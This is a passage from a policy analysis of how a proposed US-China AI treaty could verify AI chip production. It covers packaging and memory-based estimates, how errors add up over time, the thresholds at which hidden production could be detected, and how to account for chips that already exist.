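A plant that the treaty's technical body can't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's council, initially the United States and China, could also cap annual production so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw. The draft doesn't propose a number for this cap, and it leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex.

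Other proposals would require similar information. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have chipmakers and fabs report production volumes, specifications and sales to a global registry, and an international body would audit them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a registry of production sites, a record of who holds each component, and fab inspections with inventory audits. They think the inspections could start within a year if governments wanted them. Six of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include production tracking, and two include production caps.

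The case for feasibility is that few companies and plants are involved. According to the draft agreement, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, most AI chips use a 5 nm process that probably only two or three plants can run, and ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that there are few enough plants for governments to halt production altogether if monitoring failed.

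The concentration of chip production is a good argument for sending inspectors, because they would have few sites to visit. It helps outside estimates much less, because an analyst still needs to know TSMC's yield and CoWoS capacity. The list of sites also needs regular updates as production spreads to Intel, Samsung and newer TSMC processes.

### How accurate the figure would have to be

The draft treaty's threshold is low because even a small cluster can train a large model if it has enough time. By the draft's estimates, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the largest training run the treaty would allow. A thousand H100s would take 12 days, and 100,000 would take less than three hours.

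Two of the other proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* set limits on computing speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10¹⁷ operations per second and ban anything above 10¹⁹. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. At the H100's 16-bit speed, these limits are equivalent to about 100 to 100,000 H100s.

The illustrative errors in the CoWoS calculation combined to 16%. On the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell packages that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025, that is about 1.1 million packages. This is one standard deviation, and a reliable test needs a much larger discrepancy. Suppose monitors investigate whenever their estimate exceeds a country's declaration by 1.64 standard deviations, which would give a false alarm 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of detecting real hidden production, the hidden amount must be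 another 1.64 standard deviations larger:

smallest quantity reliably detected ≈ 3.3 × standard error

With an error of 1.1 million, that is 3.7 million packages, more than half of everything Nvidia had shipped. The next table rearranges the formula to show the largest error at which monitors could still detect each quantity. For simplicity, it counts each package as one H100.

| Quantity to detect | H100s | Largest error on 7 million packages |
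|---|---|---|
| Cluster covered by the draft agreement | 16 | 5 (0.00007%) |
| Licence limit, *A Narrow Path* | 100 | 30 (0.0004%) |
| Licence limit, *Keep the Future Human* | 1,000 | 300 (0.004%) |
| Ban, *A Narrow Path* | 10,000 | 3,000 (0.04%) |
| Ban, *Keep the Future Human* | 100,000 | 30,000 (0.4%) |

No published estimate comes close to the accuracy in any of these rows. Epoch AI's combined total for Hopper and Blackwell was 160,000 packages too low, even though two larger errors partly cancelled out.

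Production accounting has an advantage over searching for data centres when chips are spread across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government could split a training run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw only about 6 MW, so satellites and electricity records might not reveal it. An accurate balance would still show all 100,000 chips as unaccounted for.

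### How errors build up over time

A chip balance adds up production over many periods, so the error in its total depends on whether the errors in each period cancel. Suppose output is steady at 1.75 million packages a quarter, and each quarterly estimate has an error of 10%, or 175,000 packages. If the errors are independent, the error for a year is √4 × 175,000 = 350,000 packages, or 5% of the year's output. If all four have the same cause, such as a missing supplier or a wrong HBM price, they add up to 700,000 packages, or 10%.

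| Quarters | Total output | Independent errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 million | 175,000 (10%) | 175,000 (10%) |
| 4 | 7 million | 350,000 (5%) | 700,000 (10%) |
| 12 | 21 million | 610,000 (2.9%) | 2.1 million (10%) |
| 20 | 35 million | 780,000 (2.2%) | 3.5 million (10%) |

Even when the errors are independent, the number of packages in doubt keeps growing while the percentage falls. The proposals set their thresholds in absolute amounts of computing power, so a falling percentage is of little help. Real estimates contain both independent errors and errors shared across quarters. If each is 10%, the combined error is 14% for one quarter, 11% for a year and just over 10% for five years.

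Some errors do disappear. If an analyst dates a package to December instead of January, one quarter is too high and the next is too low by the same amount, so the running total is right once both are counted. A company's disclosure can also correct an error shared by every past quarter, as Amazon's count of its Trainium2 chips did for Epoch AI.

### A bound as the production entry

Entering an upper bound as the production figure would make chips seem to disappear. In the balance from the first section, a country made 200,000 accelerators and inspectors correctly counted a closing stock of 600,000. With the bound of 210,000 entered instead, the balance would predict a stock of 610,000 and show 10,000 chips missing. Repeating the mistake every quarter would raise the false shortage to 40,000 in a year. The error could be far larger with real data, since the CoWoS ceiling for Blackwells shipped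 by October 2025 was 6.2 million and Nvidia had shipped 3 million.

A best estimate would avoid this bias, but it would still need to be accurate for each model and period. It would also lack serial numbers, which the draft treaty calls for in its registers when available. Without them, inspectors couldn't tell whether a chip in a data centre was one a factory had declared.

If a country outside the agreement refuses inspections, an estimate of its production may be the only figure available. The balance should then record that estimate as a range, so that nobody later mistakes the difference between two estimates for missing chips.

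### A bound as a ceiling on declarations

An upper bound on a country's chip production can expose a declaration that is too high. A country might overstate its production to pass off smuggled chips as its own, or to win a larger share of a production cap. Catching this without false accusations requires a strict upper bound, because actual production can exceed a best estimate.

A country hiding chips would more likely declare too few than too many, and a production ceiling can't show that. If its inputs allowed 260,000 accelerators and it declares 200,000, it could be hiding the other 60,000, or low yields or idle packaging lines could have kept it from making them.

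Detecting the shortfall requires a lower bound, the fewest accelerators that the inputs used must have produced. Suppose each of the 200,000 declared packages has eight HBM stacks, and delivery records and a stock check show that the country's packagers used 2.1 million stacks. If at least 85% of packages passed, the country made at least:

2,100,000 ÷ 8 × 0.85 ≈ 223,000 packages

The declaration is therefore at least 23,000 too low. But at a packaging yield of 65%, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for CoWoS-L, the minimum falls to 171,000 and the declaration could be true. Inspectors would need good records of deliveries, stocks and yields to calculate a useful lower bound, and getting those records would require much of the same access as an audit.

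An upper bound would be more useful for checking compliance with the draft treaty's production cap. If the cap were 250,000 and a country's inputs allowed at most 210,000, the country couldn't have exceeded the cap, whatever it declared. If the inputs allowed 260,000, inspectors would have to find out how many it made.

### A bound as a guide for inspectors

Inspectors can work with much less accurate estimates if they use them only to decide where to look. A bad estimate then leads to a wasted visit rather than a false accusation. For example, the HBM that analysts couldn't account for in late 2024 would have justified checking the memory makers' shipping records for that quarter.

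Speed matters more here than precision. An inspector relying on Epoch AI's component data in late November 2026 would have been almost a year behind. Inspectors would also need to make some random visits, because if they went only where the estimates looked suspicious, a country could hide production where the estimates are least reliable.

### Are estimates enough for large violations?

There is a reasonable case that production bounds can reveal a large violation, because it would need a large amount of material. Making a million undeclared B300s in 2025 would have taken 11% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 12% of the HBM market. Epoch AI's figures imply an error of about 6% of the market in the gap between HBM supply and known use. By the rule above, monitors could reliably detect hidden use of about 20% of the market, or 1.6 million B300s. That is less than half the 3.7 million packages from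 the CoWoS calculation, though shared errors would raise the true limit.

There is also a precedent in arms control. Baker notes that under some treaties the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's weapons using only satellites and, presumably, spies. But satellites could track the weapons themselves, while a chip analyst has to infer the number of accelerators from materials. And 1.6 million B300s are equivalent to about 4 million H100s, 40 times the highest limit in the table of thresholds.

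Smaller quantities matter because of smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A perfect production count would not have stopped them, because the chips left their factories normally, but it would have made the loss visible. If inspectors found 450,000 fewer chips than the balance predicted, and the production figure had an error of 1.1 million, they couldn't tell whether chips had been smuggled or the production figure was too high. To detect a loss of that size reliably, they would need an error below 140,000, or 2% of 7 million.

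On these numbers, the proposals rightly require declared and audited counts for the production entry, and the nuclear record supports this. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems, which combine declarations with on-site checks. Weaker systems missed undeclared sites, and Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Audited counts could also miss a hidden packaging line, but a bound on its supplies of dies and memory would also bound its output.

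The methods for audits on this scale are not ready. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that methods for checking AI agreements vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Baker suggests starting with an incomplete system and expanding it, as happened with nuclear inspections. Estimates could help direct the early inspections, as long as nobody treats them as counts.

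### The chips that already exist

Audits of new production would leave the opening stock, the number of chips that already exist, uncertain. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of existing AI chips and called public estimates "often very uncertain". The draft treaty gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million for the number of H100s smuggled into China.

*How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how many existing chips a country could hide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. *How to Catch a GPU* assumes that investigators could trace all but about a million of these remaining chips. It treats that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

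That million isn't a true upper bound, because the 20.2 million is an estimate. If the real total were 5% higher, about 2 million chips would be unaccounted for, and if it were 5% lower, almost none would be. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the 20.2 million chips to particular data centres, though it searched only for large ones.

The draft agreement treats the opening stock of chips as important even though new chips will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. It therefore calls for a direct search for existing chips instead of a calculation from past production. Monitoring would start with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, then reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Reaching the smallest clusters would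 take up to two years, even though the treaty text requires a complete register within 120 days.

Past production would then provide a check on the search. If inspectors found 19 million chips and the highest defensible production total was 22 million, up to 3 million could still be hidden, in storage or already scrapped. Records of new production wouldn't reduce that number. This gap should matter less as the old chips wear out, which the draft expects to take only a few years, but chips kept switched off could last longer.
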